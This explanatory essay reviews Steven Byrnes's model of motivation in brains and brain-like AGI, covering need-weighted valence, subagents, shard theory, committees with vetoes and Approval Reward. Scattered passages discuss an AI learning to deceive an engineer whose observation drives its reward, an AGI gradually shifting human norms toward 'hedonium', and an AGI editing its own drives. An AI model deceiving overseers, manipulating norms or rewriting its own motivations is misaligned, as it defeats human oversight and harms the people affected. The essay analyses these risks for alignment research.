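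The best support comes from rats that had learned to work for food while hungry. When tested full, they still pressed the lever often but rarely opened the flap to the food. Dickinson had a similar experience on holiday in Sicily, when he ate watermelon and later vomited after drinking too much wine. The next morning he set off to find more watermelon and felt no nausea until he was close to the stalls. In a 2026 update, Byrnes says he had oversimplified. Once Dickinson had gagged on the fruit, the thought of eating it would probably have made him nauseous even from far away, so some bodily predictions must work at a greater distance than the story suggests.

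Dayan and Berridge discuss a different explanation, which Nathaniel Daw and colleagues proposed in 2005. A rat may work out that sugar water is now worth more but be unsure because the situation is new, so it acts from habit until it has tasted the drink again. Under both explanations, the direct influence of present need is strongest when the reward is close. If Byrnes is right about distance, a brain-like AGI's drives could block the last step of a long project after having had little direct influence on the decision to start it.

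### Weighting a plan by present need

The salt experiment suggests an arrangement with two layers. Learned predictors report what a plan will bring, and hardwired circuits weight each item in the report by the body's present need. In its simplest form, the circuits' own calculation is

H = n₁(m)p₁ + n₂(m)p₂ + …

Here p₁ is the predicted amount of one thing, such as food, and n₁(m) is the weight on it when the body is in state m. The reward bases model also weights learned quantities by need, but those quantities are values rather than forecasts of bodily events like p₁. A salt predictor isn't a module, because its output is the same whether salt would help or harm the body.

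Suppose an agent can eat pasta with a friend or go for a walk with the same friend. The evaluator's guess is 4 for both plans, regardless of hunger. The weight on food is 2 when the agent is hungry and −1 when it is too full. The weight on company is always 1, and α is 0.5.

| Plan | State | Guess (G) | Predicted food | Predicted company | Circuits' calculation (H) | Final valence (v) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
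| Pasta | Hungry | 4 | 4 | 2 | 10 | 7 |
| Pasta | Too full | 4 | 4 | 2 | −2 | 1 |
| Walk | Hungry | 4 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Walk | Too full | 4 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 3 |

The agent eats when it is hungry and walks when it is too full, although neither the evaluator nor any prediction has changed. *Modeling the effects of motivation on choice and learning* (2020) notes that most food still appeals to an animal close to its ideal state, so the weight probably turns negative only after overeating.

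The general idea is older than Byrnes's model. According to *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* (2018), the psychologist Frederick Toates suggested in the 1980s that hunger makes both food and the cues for it more attractive. *"Wanting" versus "needing" related value* (Bosulu, Allaire and colleagues, 2022) pooled 22 human brain-imaging studies of cues that predicted a reward and 16 of hungry people perceiving food. The cues consistently activated the striatum and a midbrain area rich in dopamine neurons, while food mainly activated the middle insula, which helps monitor the state of the body. This could mean the brain handles learned predictions and present needs separately. But the rewards in the first group were mostly money or points, so the contrast may partly reflect the difference between money and food.

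The body's current needs also affect what the evaluator learns next. *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* (2019) reports that, under normal conditions, a salty drink pushed the activity of rats' dopamine neurons below its resting level. After salt depletion, the same drink produced larger peaks than sugar did. If these neurons train the evaluator, a single taste during salt depletion would start to correct its estimate of the drink's value.

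Byrnes thinks engineers could use the two-layer arrangement to control an AGI, though he has no detailed plan for building this. In *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*, he compares it to a steering wheel that turns a car's wheels instantly. A supervisor could alter the AGI's motivations by changing a weight, without waiting for the evaluator to relearn. But predictions fade with distance, which would be a problem because the supervisor would most want to redirect the AGI's long-range plans.

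### Is a shifting ranking a conflict?

The agent in the table reaches one verdict at a time, so it has unity of control. But it reverses its ranking of pasta and walking after a large meal, which might seem to count against unity of ranking.

A consistent agent can also value food more when it is hungry. Dayan and Berridge write the value of a situation as V(s, m), where s is the external situation and m is the state of the body. On this view, pasta when hungry and pasta when full are different options, and a single fixed ranking can put the first above a walk and the second below it. Hunger therefore changes the available options without changing the ranking in the table.

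This reply is correct about the table, but if every difference in circumstances creates a new option, no pattern of choices will ever be inconsistent. A stricter test is whether the agent in one state would undo what it chose in the other. An agent that walks after lunch and eats pasta at seven passes, because when it is full it has no reason to stop its later, hungry self from eating.

Shopping for a later meal is harder. Suppose the agent is too full after lunch and has to decide whether to buy pasta for dinner, when it will be hungry. It should use the weight that food will have at dinner, which is 2, but the hardwired circuits sense only the body's present state, so they use −1. If the plan to buy pasta has the same guess and predictions as before, it scores 1. If going home without pasta scores 2, the agent buys nothing, and at dinner it would reverse that choice if it could.

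The agent could avoid this mistake because bodily predictions fade. With dinner hours away, the circuits might rely mostly on the evaluator. If α were 0.1, buying the pasta would score 3.4 and the agent would take it home. The evaluator would still need to have learned that shopping on a full stomach helps later.

The rats that pressed the lever while full did worse. They worked for food and then left it alone, though their hunger hadn't changed in between. Their evaluators still gave lever-pressing the value it had when they were hungry, and being full affected the score only when they got close to the food. Eating the food while full would have given their evaluators a chance to learn that it was worth less in that state.

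## Does one evaluator give the agent one consistent set of desires?

The evaluator scores thoughts rather than actions, so an agent's ranking of two plans can reverse even when its body hasn't changed. In *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*, Byrnes calls this "an inevitable part of the paradigm".

The simple evaluator from the cake example adds up the weights of the active concepts. If "gym" has a weight of −3 and "healthy" has +4, the thought "I'm going to the gym" scores −3, while "I'm going to the gym to get healthy" scores +1. Acting on either thought would produce the same movements, but if staying on the sofa scores 0, the agent exercises only when the second thought comes up.

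With three options, this can produce circular choices. Each entry below is the score a plan gets when the agent thinks about only one aspect of it.

| Plan | Fitness | Weather | Company | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gym | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Sofa | −1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Walk with a friend | 1 | −1 | 5 | 5 |

Suppose an agent picks the gym over the sofa because that choice makes it think about fitness, the sofa over the walk because that choice makes it think about the rain, and the walk over the gym because that choice makes it think about its friend. The same evaluator scores every thought and always gives the same thought the same score. But the agent's preferences still form a circle, so anyone who controlled which choice came next could charge it a small fee for each switch and keep it switching forever.

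The agent's preferences stop being circular if it thinks about all three aspects every time, because it then prefers the walk to the gym and the gym to the sofa. But a real decision has far more aspects than fit into one thought, and the agent may not know which ones it has left out.

Reframing an unpleasant task with an appealing thought makes the task more attractive, but Byrnes has pointed out that it also makes the thought less attractive. Suppose the agent goes to the gym to get healthy and finds it as unpleasant as its weight of −3 implied, with no health benefit yet. The evaluator predicted +1 and the reward was −3, so the error is −4. With η at 0.5, both active weights fall by 2. "Gym" is now −5, "healthy" is +2, and the combined thought scores −3. The lower weight on "healthy" also affects other plans. A dull salad with a weight of −3 would have scored +1 as a healthy choice before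 the visit, and now it scores −1, although the agent hasn't eaten any salad. Byrnes concludes that nobody can attach one motivating thought to 500 unpleasant tasks and expect to do them all.

### Why contradictions build up

The demon that edits the agent's desires responds to one surprise at a time, and Byrnes says nothing guarantees that its edits will be consistent. The agent doesn't know everything, and it hasn't worked out how all the parts of its world model depend on each other. Someone might admire a charity and detest a tobacco company for years before learning that the company funds the charity. Each attitude was a reasonable response to the experiences behind it. Learning about the funding reveals the conflict but doesn't determine which attitude should change.

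In a 2021 exchange with readers, Byrnes argued for the same conclusion by comparing desires with beliefs. An agent in a complicated world ends up with many partial patterns rather than complete hypotheses. Each pattern rests on limited evidence and predicts only some things, and different patterns can push the agent's expectations in different directions. Byrnes applied this reasoning to desires and concluded that "subagents working against each other" should be expected by default, and are maybe even inevitable.

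He also thinks the contradictions can shrink. An agent may find a plan that serves one desire better without hurting another, like the hungry and sleepy agent that took its sandwich to bed. An agent acting on one desire can also undermine an incompatible one. For example, a smoker who throws away their cigarettes while thinking about their lungs makes the next craving harder to satisfy. An agent can also look for mismatches by imagining a plan in detail. If it assigns a party a value of 8 but expects to dislike every hour of it, one of the two estimates must be wrong, and it can correct one to match the other without going to the party.

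In *A case for AGI safety research far in advance* (2021), Byrnes lists older AI safety ideas he likes, including the claim that agents tend to modify themselves to become more coherent. But he says it is "no sure thing" that an agent's desires will become less contradictory over time. New experiences keep changing those desires, so the agent would have to remove contradictions faster than it acquires them.

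Byrnes's talk of subagents seems to conflict with his claim that the Learning Subsystem and the Steering Subsystem are not two agents. He compares them to two interconnected gears in one machine. Neither could act as an agent alone, because the Learning Subsystem depends on the Steering Subsystem's valence signal, and the Steering Subsystem has no explicit goals.

The two claims are compatible because the first is about two sets of brain structures, while the second is about learned desires, all of which depend on both sets. Byrnes was also using "subagent" loosely in 2021. In the same exchange, he said that the boundary between an AGI and the other algorithms that influence it is arbitrary. He also counted the updates that train the AGI as a subsystem that doesn't share its current goals, a standard by which almost any learning machine contains subagents.

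### Can one desire crowd out another?

Contradictory desires might coexist indefinitely, or one kind might slowly come to dominate. *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (Byrnes, 2026) examines this possibility for an AGI with two drives modeled on human ones. "Sympathy Reward" makes it rewarding to think that a friend feels good and unpleasant to think that the friend feels bad. "Approval Reward" works the same way when the friend is thinking about the agent.

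Byrnes expects Sympathy Reward to produce mostly a desire about outcomes: that people feel more pleasure and less displeasure. On its own, that desire could lead a superintelligent AI to strap everyone to tables on heroin drips, or to kill everyone and fill the universe with "hedonium", matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible. Approval Reward should push against this, because it also produces desires about how to behave, such as being honest and respecting norms. Byrnes ties these desires to pride and self-image.

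He then argues both sides in a dialogue between a pessimist and an optimist. The pessimist worries that the AGI will find a way to satisfy its desire about outcomes despite its desire to follow norms. An AGI that respects norms won't force hedonium on anybody, but it might gradually change the norms until people accept hedonium, perhaps without intending to.

To see how this could happen, suppose each unit of movement toward hedonium adds 2 to a plan's score, and breaking with current norms subtracts the square of the plan's distance from them. A jump of ten units adds 20 and subtracts 100, so the agent rejects it. But if the agent moves one unit at a time and society's norms shift to match after each step, each step adds 2 and subtracts only 1, so the agent accepts every step and after ten has moved the full ten units.

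The optimist asks why the desire to act well should be so short-sighted. An AGI that cared about what sort of force it was in the world could notice the pattern and dislike it. In the calculation, it would measure the distance from its original norms. The first step would still carry a penalty of 1, but the second would carry a penalty of 3 for a gain of only 2, so the agent would not take the second step.

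The pessimist accuses the optimist of inconsistency for calling desires about virtue safe because they aren't about outcomes, then requiring them to look far ahead. The optimist answers that Approval Reward always produced both kinds of desire, and that an agent can care about its whole life story, including the parts that haven't happened yet. But the pessimist doubts that the future part of the story will be vivid enough to affect a decision when the present part favors something else. This is the gym problem on a larger scale, because the long-run pattern can lower a plan's score only if the agent is thinking about it.

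The optimist's strongest argument is that at some intermediate strength, Sympathy Reward must do something important without overriding everything else. If the reward is strong enough, the AGI will pursue pleasure ruthlessly, and if it is weak enough, the reward will have no effect. The pessimist calls this "not an airtight argument" but accepts it.

The argument has a gap, because the safe middle range exists only if the agent can find good compromises between outcomes and virtue. Without them, its choice can jump from one extreme to the other. Suppose one plan is worth 10 for outcomes and 0 for virtue, and another is worth 0 for outcomes and 10 for virtue. If the desire about outcomes has strength s and the desire about virtue has strength 1, the plans score 10s and 10, so the agent switches completely from the second plan to the first as s rises past 1. A third plan worth 7 on each count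 scores 7s + 7, which beats both of the others when s is between about 0.43 and 2.33.

Humans have both drives and don't force each other into experience machines, which supports the optimist. The pessimist accepts this for the short term but suspects that human culture is slowly heading that way. The optimist replies that culture drifts because nobody is steering it, whereas a single dominant AGI could plan ahead. Byrnes concludes by rejecting the pessimist's original claim that the problem is intractable in principle. He still thinks crowding out could cause failure in practice, and he doesn't know which setting would prevent it.

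A desire can crowd out others without being an agent. In the calculation, one evaluator scored each small step at +1, and no part of the agent was working toward the result.

### The case for parts

Other writers think a mind's conflicts are better described as conflicts between parts. Kaj Sotala describes the brain as a collection of subagents that send bids for or against actions to the basal ganglia, which include the striatum. A bid is stronger when the subagent is more confident that the action is best, and when its concern is more important in the current situation. A subagent concerned with immediate survival can therefore usually outbid one concerned with creative exploration.

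Sotala uses this to explain why people keep habits they know are bad. In his terms, some subagents think a change would be good and others remain unconvinced. For example, people have enjoyed the taste of unhealthy food every time, but they have only read about the studies that show it is bad for them. Checking a phone out of boredom is usually worse than letting the mind wander, but it occasionally leads to a brilliant article. He also suggests the brain may track which subagents have predicted best in each kind of situation and give their bids extra weight.

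Byrnes's model can explain the food example without subagents. If credit assignment responds strongly to first-hand experience and weakly to hearsay, a single evaluator will overrate tasty food. And if the basal ganglia add up the bids for each action and pick the highest total, they are doing the same thing as one evaluator adding up the weights of active concepts. Sotala adds the claim that the sources of the bids hold separate views about what to do.

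Shard theory, which the AI safety researchers Alex Turner and Quintin Pope introduced in 2022, starts from much the same account of learning as Byrnes's. When a baby gets a reward for tasting juice, credit assignment strengthens whatever mental activity led to the juice. Over time this builds a "juice shard", a learned value that influences decisions mostly in situations like the ones that trained it, such as when juice is in sight. An adult has many shards, and the context determines which of them affect a decision. On this view, someone can be generous with friends and ruthless in business without having an underlying rule for trading one off against the other.

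The agent that ate cake in front of its friends already behaves somewhat like this. Its weight of −8 on "watched" has a large effect when others are present and none when the agent is alone. A psychologist could call that weight an approval shard and predict the agent's behavior correctly. Turner and Pope compare most shards to a thermostat or a bacterium rather than to a little person. Thermostats and bacteria steer toward something without having a detailed model of the world.

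### A committee with vetoes

The AI alignment researcher John Wentworth made a more mathematical case for subagents in 2019. He pointed out that an agent can avoid circular preferences without having a utility function, which gives each outcome a number. The agent may have no preference between some pairs of options and stay with whatever it already has. His point answers theorists who often argue that a sensible agent must have a utility function because an agent with circular preferences wastes resources.

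Suppose a committee of two decides where an agent lives. One member cares only about quiet and the other only about company, and either can veto a move to a place that is worse by that member's standard.

| Home | Quiet | Company |
|---|---|---|
| Hut | 1 | 1 |
| Cabin | 4 | 2 |
| Flat | 2 | 4 |
| House | 5 | 5 |

The committee will move from the hut to any other home, and from any home to the house. But it won't move between the cabin and the flat, because the quiet member objects to leaving the cabin and the company member objects to leaving the flat. An agent that starts in the hut will therefore settle in whichever of those two it hears about first.

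An indifferent agent would leave the cabin if the flat came with a small bonus, but this agent would stay. Suppose the flat gets a balcony that raises both of its scores by 0.5. Its score for quiet is now 2.5, which is still less than the cabin's 4, so the quiet member still objects. No utility function can reproduce these choices. If one home had a higher utility, the agent would move to it from the other, and if the utilities were equal, adding the balcony would make the agent move to the flat.

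Yet nobody can exploit this agent the way they could exploit the one choosing between the gym, the sofa and the walk. It accepts only moves that raise at least one member's score and lower neither, so if both scores also rise with money, no series of moves can bring the agent back to where it started with less money.

Wentworth showed that a committee of this kind can represent any non-circular preferences over a finite set of options, though some require a committee of more than two members. The economists Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok had already proved a related result in 2004 for choices with uncertain outcomes.

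Wentworth's main real-world example is financial markets. Each trader refuses deals that would leave them worse off, but the market as a whole generally has no utility function, because its choices depend on how past trades have divided the wealth. Human choices also seem to depend heavily on history, so he proposed that people behave roughly like committees. He bet that a complete scan of a human brain would look more like several optimizers negotiating than a single one.

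So the number of evaluators doesn't tell us how consistent an agent is, since a mind with one evaluator can keep cycling through the same options, while a committee whose members never agree about the cabin and the flat can't.

The theorem describes choices, though, not the mechanism that produces them. A program with no members would make the same choices as the committee if it followed a list of permitted moves between the four homes. In Byrnes's model, every thought gets a single number, so two plans never end in this kind of standoff. The closest equivalent to a veto is an override by the hardwired circuits. An animal that refuses any risk above a fixed limit could be relying on such an override.

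### The deal the members would make

In 2023, Wentworth and David Lorell argued against Wentworth's earlier view. A committee with vetoes never takes a sure loss, but it can miss gains that both members would welcome.

Suppose a coin flip will decide which of two offers the committee receives. The first adds 4 to the quiet member's score and takes 1 from the company member's. The second does the reverse. If the members keep their vetoes, they will reject either offer and gain nothing. If they agree beforehand to accept whichever one comes, each can expect a gain of 0.5 × 4 − 0.5 × 1, or 1.5, so both should vote for the agreement. A committee that keeps making such agreements ends up accepting any offer that raises a weighted sum of its members' scores, so it has a utility function.

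The agreement has to be binding, because once the coin has landed, one member stands to lose 1 and would veto the offer if it still could. People enforce agreements with contracts and reputations, but it isn't obvious what would stop a drive or a shard from using its veto. An evaluator trained on total reward doesn't have this problem. It would learn to score each offer at +3, and the agent would accept, as if the members had made their agreement before the agent learned anything.

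An agent with incomplete preferences might also collect the gain without ranking every option. It could compare whole plans in advance, discard any plan that another one beats by every standard, and stick to one of the plans that remain. "Accept either offer" beats "reject both", and the agent can still have no preference between the cabin and the flat. Sami Petersen has defended incomplete preferences along these lines. If he's right, Wentworth and Lorell have shown that vetoes are wasteful when an agent considers each offer separately, but not that every sensible agent will end up with one utility function.

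### Do the parts think at the same time?

To negotiate, each member of an inner committee would have to think, and the brain may not be able to support several thinkers at once. Seth Herd, who worked in computational cognitive neuroscience for about two decades, argues that strategic thinking depends on a tightly connected set of higher brain areas called the global workspace, which can work out only one strategy at a time. This fits Byrnes's view that a thought involves practically the whole cortex. Herd accepts that goals compete in parallel for control of the workspace, but he thinks they do so through fairly simple associations and predicted rewards, and that any scheme with several steps requires the whole system. He therefore thinks a person is aware of such a scheme while making it, though they may forget it later.

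Some who disagree with Herd point to self-deception. One gives the example of wanting both to save money and to have pizza, and being tempted to order quickly to avoid noticing the cost. Ordering quickly seems to serve the desire for pizza by keeping the cost from triggering the desire to save.

Ordinary reinforcement could produce the same behavior. Suppose the person has sometimes hesitated, noticed the price and given up, and has sometimes ordered at once and enjoyed the pizza. Credit assignment will make the thought "order it now" more attractive, because that thought was active when things ended well. The resulting habit works against saving, but the process that formed it doesn't have to represent the desire to save or predict its effects.

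Byrnes gives a similar explanation of why people feel that one part of them is pleading with another. Suppose someone is so tired that even "I'll go to the gym and get healthy" scores badly. The thought "I'll be healthy" is still appealing by itself, so the Thought Generator keeps searching for an appealing way to get healthy, such as doing it from the couch or going to the gym to impress friends as well. The person may experience this as one part of the brain arguing for exercise and another refusing. In Byrnes's account, the same system scores health well and exertion badly, so the search continues without succeeding.

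Sotala draws a different conclusion from the bottleneck. Any mind with a large store of memories can bring only a few of them together in one place, so he thinks it is far more efficient to run many thought processes in parallel and let them take turns in the workspace. If those processes do much of their reasoning before their turn, they could be more like agents than Herd allows. The disagreement is then about how much planning happens outside the workspace, and Herd says all the evidence on this is indirect.

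### What would make a part an agent?

To oppose another part deliberately, a part would need its own memory, so that it could return to its aim after an interruption. It would also need the ability to plan several steps toward that aim, and a model of its rivals, so that it could predict what they would do and prepare for it. The candidates so far differ a good deal on these points.

| Candidate | Memory | Planning | Model of rivals |
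|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on one concept | One number | None | None |
| Module with its own value function | Its learned values | None required | None required |
| Learned desire, while the agent is thinking about it | The whole agent's | The whole agent's | The whole agent's |
| Separate planner with its own world model | Its own | Its own | Possible |

Even the competing modules in the reinforcement learning experiments don't need to represent one another. A food module, for example, stores what it has learned about food but doesn't need any information about a water module.

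Learned desires are harder to classify, because an agent can do very clever things to satisfy one. Some people freeze their credit card in a block of ice so that they can't spend on impulse. That takes memory, planning and an accurate model of a future temptation. But these belong to the whole person, who happened to be thinking about savings at the time. When the same person sees a coat they like a week later, they can use the same memory and intelligence to get it, including their knowledge of where the card is and how to melt ice.

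Two desires that share a memory can't keep secrets from each other as two people in conflict can, except when the agent fails to recall something or avoids thinking about it. So learned desires in Byrnes's model don't pass the test as separate agents. The conflict over the credit card is more like a conflict between the same person on two different days, and it threatens the agent's unity over time more than its unity at any one moment.

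This answer depends on the agent having one Thought Generator and one memory. A human can't add a second cortex, but engineers could run several Thought Generators side by side, perhaps so that a brain-like AGI could work on several projects at once. If each kept its own notes and kept learning from its own experiences, their evaluators would gradually diverge. Each could then plan at the same time as the others and keep its plans to itself, even if they had all started with the same innate drives.

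## Why do some desires feel like one's own if one evaluator scores them all?

A prisoner on hunger strike for freedom wants both to eat and to keep fasting, but the two desires feel different. The prisoner might say that the wish for freedom comes from reason, or from their best self, while hunger is an urge that intrudes from outside. Psychologists call a desire ego-syntonic if it fits a person's sense of self and ego-dystonic if it doesn't.

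One could explain this feeling by placing the self in Byrnes's Learning Subsystem and the source of the urges in his Steering Subsystem. The brain theorist Jeff Hawkins holds roughly this view. In *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions* (2025), Byrnes writes that it is part of why Hawkins dismisses the risk of human extinction from AGI. If Hawkins were right, the prisoner's conflict would be between two parts of the brain.

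Byrnes thinks both desires come from innate drives. He asks why the prisoner cares about freedom and not, say, about ironing the wrinkles out of dollar bills. If the prisoner cares about freedom because it leads to something else, the same question applies to that, so eventually something has to feel good or bad for no further reason. A cortex that had learned only to predict sensory input would have beliefs but no preferences. Similarly, if the game-playing program MuZero always received a reward of zero, it would act at random forever and never start pursuing justice. Byrnes also points out that some small groups of cells in the rodent hypothalamus orchestrate parenting and sociability, and others orchestrate aggression.

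The rodent findings show that the Steering Subsystem can produce more than crude urges, though they are far from explaining a hunger strike. The other arguments concern how a desire begins, but something else may sustain it. The wish for freedom could persist in the evaluator's learned weights long after the rewards that trained it have stopped. Hunger comes more directly from hardwired circuits that sense the state of the body.

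Someone who is both hungry and sleepy will probably give in to whichever feeling is stronger. But the prisoner may plan ahead to keep fasting, by announcing the fast to a newspaper or asking friends not to bring food, and would hardly ever plan so carefully to make sure of eating. Simple hardwired drives lie behind both the desire to fast and the desire to eat, so it isn't obvious why only the desire to fast leads to this kind of planning.

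### How Approval Reward works

Byrnes's answer depends on Approval Reward, the innate drive that makes it pleasant when a friend thinks well of us. In the basic case, Adam and Zoe are talking and she is paying attention to him. Hardwired circuits in Adam's brain reward him if Zoe seems pleased and punish him if she seems displeased. The effect is larger if he regards her as a friend and if the encounter feels important, which is tracked by his level of bodily arousal. Byrnes uses this to explain why 13-year-olds copy 17-year-olds and ignore 40-year-olds.

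The circuits also respond when Adam imagines Zoe's reaction. This reward is much weaker than the one from her actual reaction, but he can get it at any time. Byrnes wouldn't be surprised if some people thought about how they look to others 10,000 times a day, often without noticing. The pleasure this gives them is sometimes what we call pride.

Suppose an engineer secretly presses a reward button whenever they notice a robot following the rules. Byrnes expects the robot to learn a desire to be noticed following the rules, and to deceive people when that works better, because its reward depends on what the engineer sees. Approval Reward differs because it depends partly on the person's own thoughts, so it can reward honesty that nobody else will ever discover.

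### Why approval brings foresight

*Rooting Out Free Will Intuitions* (Byrnes, 2024, revised 2026) distinguishes thoughts about a thing from self-reflective thoughts, in which the thinker also appears. Someone doing algebra might think "now solve for x" or "here I am at my desk, solving for x." Byrnes argues that picturing oneself is closely associated with thinking about how one looks to others, so imagined approval has a much larger effect on self-reflective thoughts than on thoughts about the thing alone.

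Some made-up scores show what this could do to the prisoner's decision:

| Thought | Food and hunger | Imagined approval | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Bread" | +5 | 0 | +5 |
| "Another day without food" | −4 | 0 | −4 |
| "I'm breaking my fast" | +5 | −8 | −3 |
| "I'm fasting for freedom" | −4 | +6 | +2 |

Eating scores much higher than fasting as long as the prisoner doesn't think about themselves. Once they do, fasting scores higher, even though the bread and the hunger haven't changed. A single evaluator can produce both rankings, just as it could score the gym high under one description and low under another.

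If bread is within reach, the first thought may be enough to make the prisoner grab it. But if the prisoner considers a more elaborate plan, such as "I'll be weaker by midnight, so I'll ask the guard to leave a tray by my bed," the plan relies on a prediction about the prisoner's own mind, so it is likely to call up "I'm breaking my fast." The score drops to −3 and the Thought Generator moves on. Asking the guard to take the tray away relies on the same prediction, but it calls up "I'm fasting for freedom," which scores +2. That plan stays in mind long enough for the prisoner to improve it.

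Byrnes gives the example of a person trying to quit smoking. They might empty their father's bag, take a cigarette from the bottom and put the rest back without once thinking "I'm smoking again." But they would struggle to plan a visit to a friend who smokes so that the smell would break their resolution, because they can't form that plan without thinking about the resolution.

### From planning to ownership

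*The Active Self* (Byrnes, 2024, revised 2026) explains how this difference in planning could make a desire feel like one's own. People learn a model of their own mind, much as they learn models of other things. In most people, the model includes an inner agent, the self, that makes decisions and wants whatever the mind persistently plans to achieve. The prisoner makes careful plans to fast, so in the prisoner's model, the self wants to fast. If the prisoner eats anyway, the model represents this as an outside force overcoming the self. Someone who scratches an itch while trying hard not to will describe it the same way.

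Byrnes doesn't think this inner agent corresponds to anything in the brain. On his account, a desire feels like an intruder because the person's sustained planning opposes it. That opposition doesn't show where in the brain the desire originates, so the feeling is poor evidence for a second evaluator.

The account also implies that which of two desires feels like one's own could depend on what one's friends admire. Suppose someone likes both reading in bed and walking alone. If their friends admire people who spend time outdoors, they may complain that they missed a walk because they're addicted to a silly book. If their friends are bookish, they may complain that restlessness kept them from reading.

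Byrnes used to attribute this to wishful thinking, since it's nice to see one's bad habits as external. He now prefers the explanation based on planning, partly because of the example of a tired person who says, "Screw being 'my best self', I'm tired, I'm going to sleep." The decision is unflattering, so wishful thinking should have led the person to blame the tiredness, but they still treat the decision as their own. Byrnes can say that "I'm going to sleep" scored well at that moment despite the loss of approval. Approval strongly influences which desires feel like one's own, but it doesn't determine this alone.

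### Willpower without a second evaluator

Byrnes describes willpower as a way of controlling attention, so it may not require a part of the mind that can overrule the rest. Someone lying in bed finds the thought of the soft pillow appealing, but also likes the thought "I'm getting up." If they hold the second thought firmly in mind, the thought of the pillow can't displace it, and they get up.

Trying to keep a tempting thought out of mind often fails, and Byrnes suggests that an innate drive makes concentrating unpleasant. Concentration shuts out stray thoughts, some of which would have been useful, so evolution had a reason to discourage it. Suppose "I'm getting up" scores +3, and the effort of keeping the pillow out of mind subtracts 2. The plan still scores +1, so the person gets up. On a worse morning the same effort might subtract 4, and the plan would score −1. Byrnes doesn't think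 anyone has yet done an experiment to look for a signal of this drive in the brain.

Philosophers disagree about whether people can resist their strongest desire while they have it. *How Is Willpower Possible?* argues that some exertions of willpower are full-blooded actions against that desire, and proposes a divided mind to explain them. *Is Synchronic Self-Control Possible?* draws on computational models and neuroscience to argue that such resistance is impossible.

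Byrnes's model supports the view that people never act against their strongest desire, if that means the thought with the highest valence at that moment, all costs included. But a person might get up because they didn't give the pillow their full attention, even though it could have scored higher than getting up if they had. In Sripada's *The atoms of self-control*, self-control also consists of small mental actions, which regulate brief states such as the pull of a striking object on attention. If this is right, willpower doesn't require a second evaluator. Someone who thinks the mind is divided could still ask what directs attention, and Byrnes would answer that the same valence signal does.

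### How well does the account hold up?

The least controversial claim is that approval acts as a reward. *The Role of Social Reinforcement in Norm Transmission and Cultural Evolution* argues, independently of Byrnes, that approval and disapproval worked as reinforcement and punishment from early in human history and helped spread norms.

Some evidence also suggests that people's responses to approval can vary separately from their responses to other rewards. Zhou, Angus and colleagues (2026) found that people with more rivalrous narcissism had a weaker early brain response to rewarding social feedback, but narcissism was unrelated to the brain's response to money. However, the researchers interpret the weaker response as disengagement for self-protection, which could be a learned habit rather than a weak innate drive.

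Neither result tests the later steps, from approval to self-image and from self-image to planning. Byrnes relies mostly on introspection and everyday behavior for those steps. The cell groups he thinks produce Approval Reward are hypothetical, and brain scans can't pick out such small clusters in the human hypothalamus.

Private resolutions are a difficulty because nobody else is there to approve. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes writes that the thought of someone catching him in a lie bothers him even when that person wouldn't mind, but annoying people in public hardly bothers him if he's confident that he is right. He concludes that he mainly takes pride in being honest and correct, and isn't just trying to please whoever is present.

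He suggests two ways such pride can develop. A man might become a proud wine connoisseur because people he admires love wine. Or he might love the taste first, come to admire others who share his enthusiasm, and then feel proud when he imagines their approval. The imagined approval could even come from Jesus or a cartoon character.

Allowing imagined audiences lets the theory account for private resolutions, but it also makes the theory harder to test, because people can imagine someone who approves of almost any resolution. A fair test would require identifying the audience before predicting which desires feel like one's own. The closest thing to this is an anecdote from one of Byrnes's readers, who deliberately replaced their imagined judge with a fictional character and began to feel proud of doing things for their own benefit, which had almost never happened before.

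Byrnes also hasn't settled whether human pride can last on imagined approval alone. He compares it to the fear someone would feel sitting on a sealed box with a giant spider inside. Knowing that the spider can't get out doesn't immediately stop the fear. Over years, though, pride might fade unless real people occasionally approved or disapproved.

People who care little about approval should have a weaker self-image and fewer desires they disown. Byrnes thinks sociopaths are like this because low bodily arousal weakens their Approval Reward, and he says at least some of them seem to lack a strong sense of self. PsyPost reports a study in which people with more psychopathic traits were less likely to identify with social relationships. This finding fits, but it would also fit almost any theory in which these people care less about others.

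Sociopaths' impulsiveness is harder to explain, because without shame to interrupt their plans, they should be able to plan carefully for any desire. Byrnes attributes the impulsiveness to low arousal as well, because low arousal also causes boredom and thrill-seeking. He may be right, but then sociopaths differ from other people in at least two relevant ways, so they don't provide a clean test.

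A simpler explanation for the prisoner's foresight is that freedom is far away and bread is close. Distant goals need planning whether or not anyone approves of them. To tell the two explanations apart, we would need to look at long-term plans for things people are ashamed of. For example, a heavy drinker may hide bottles around the house and invent errands days in advance. This takes a lot of thought about how they look to others, and on Byrnes's account that thought should make them abandon the plan. He could reply that the drinker is thinking something kinder, such as "I'm getting myself through a hard week." But unless researchers can detect that thought independently, the reply could explain away any counterexample.

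### An AGI without Approval Reward

Byrnes expects a brain-like AGI to lack Approval Reward unless its programmers add it. Such an AGI would still have higher-order preferences, but they would come from ordinary reasoning about means and ends. Wanting something mainly makes the agent more likely to get it. So if the AGI likes the thought of a better solar cell, it should also like the thought of itself wanting one.

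In the prisoner's table, this means deleting the column for imagined approval. "I'm breaking my fast" would then score +5, the same as "bread," and an elaborate plan to get food would no longer defeat itself. An AGI like this could use all its foresight to pursue any of its desires, and it would have little reason to regard one of them as not its own.

An AGI without Approval Reward could still have conflicting desires. If it wanted both to work on solar cells and to explore an unrelated puzzle, Byrnes tentatively expects that it would divide its time between them without the inner battle that people experience. Reflection would mostly help it pursue the desires it already had. In a human, or in an AGI with Approval Reward, reflection can change behavior much more, because it favors desires that seem good when the person or AGI thinks about having them.

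Byrnes expects an AGI without Approval Reward to pursue distant goals relentlessly, which is hard to reconcile with his account of human patience. He argues that someone saving up for a car is almost always getting an immediate reward from pride, as is an 18-year-old who takes a chemistry class to become a doctor 15 years later. If the thought of a distant result can motivate the AGI by itself, it should be able to motivate the student too, and pride may matter less to human planning than he suggests.

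Even if the AGI planned equally well for both desires, they might still conflict. It could block its own access to the puzzle while thinking about solar cells, then find a way around the block while thinking about the puzzle. A schedule with time for both would serve it better, and a good planner would probably find one. But an AGI that could edit its own drives could instead remove one of the two desires permanently.

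## How would the evaluator judge a plan to change its own drives?

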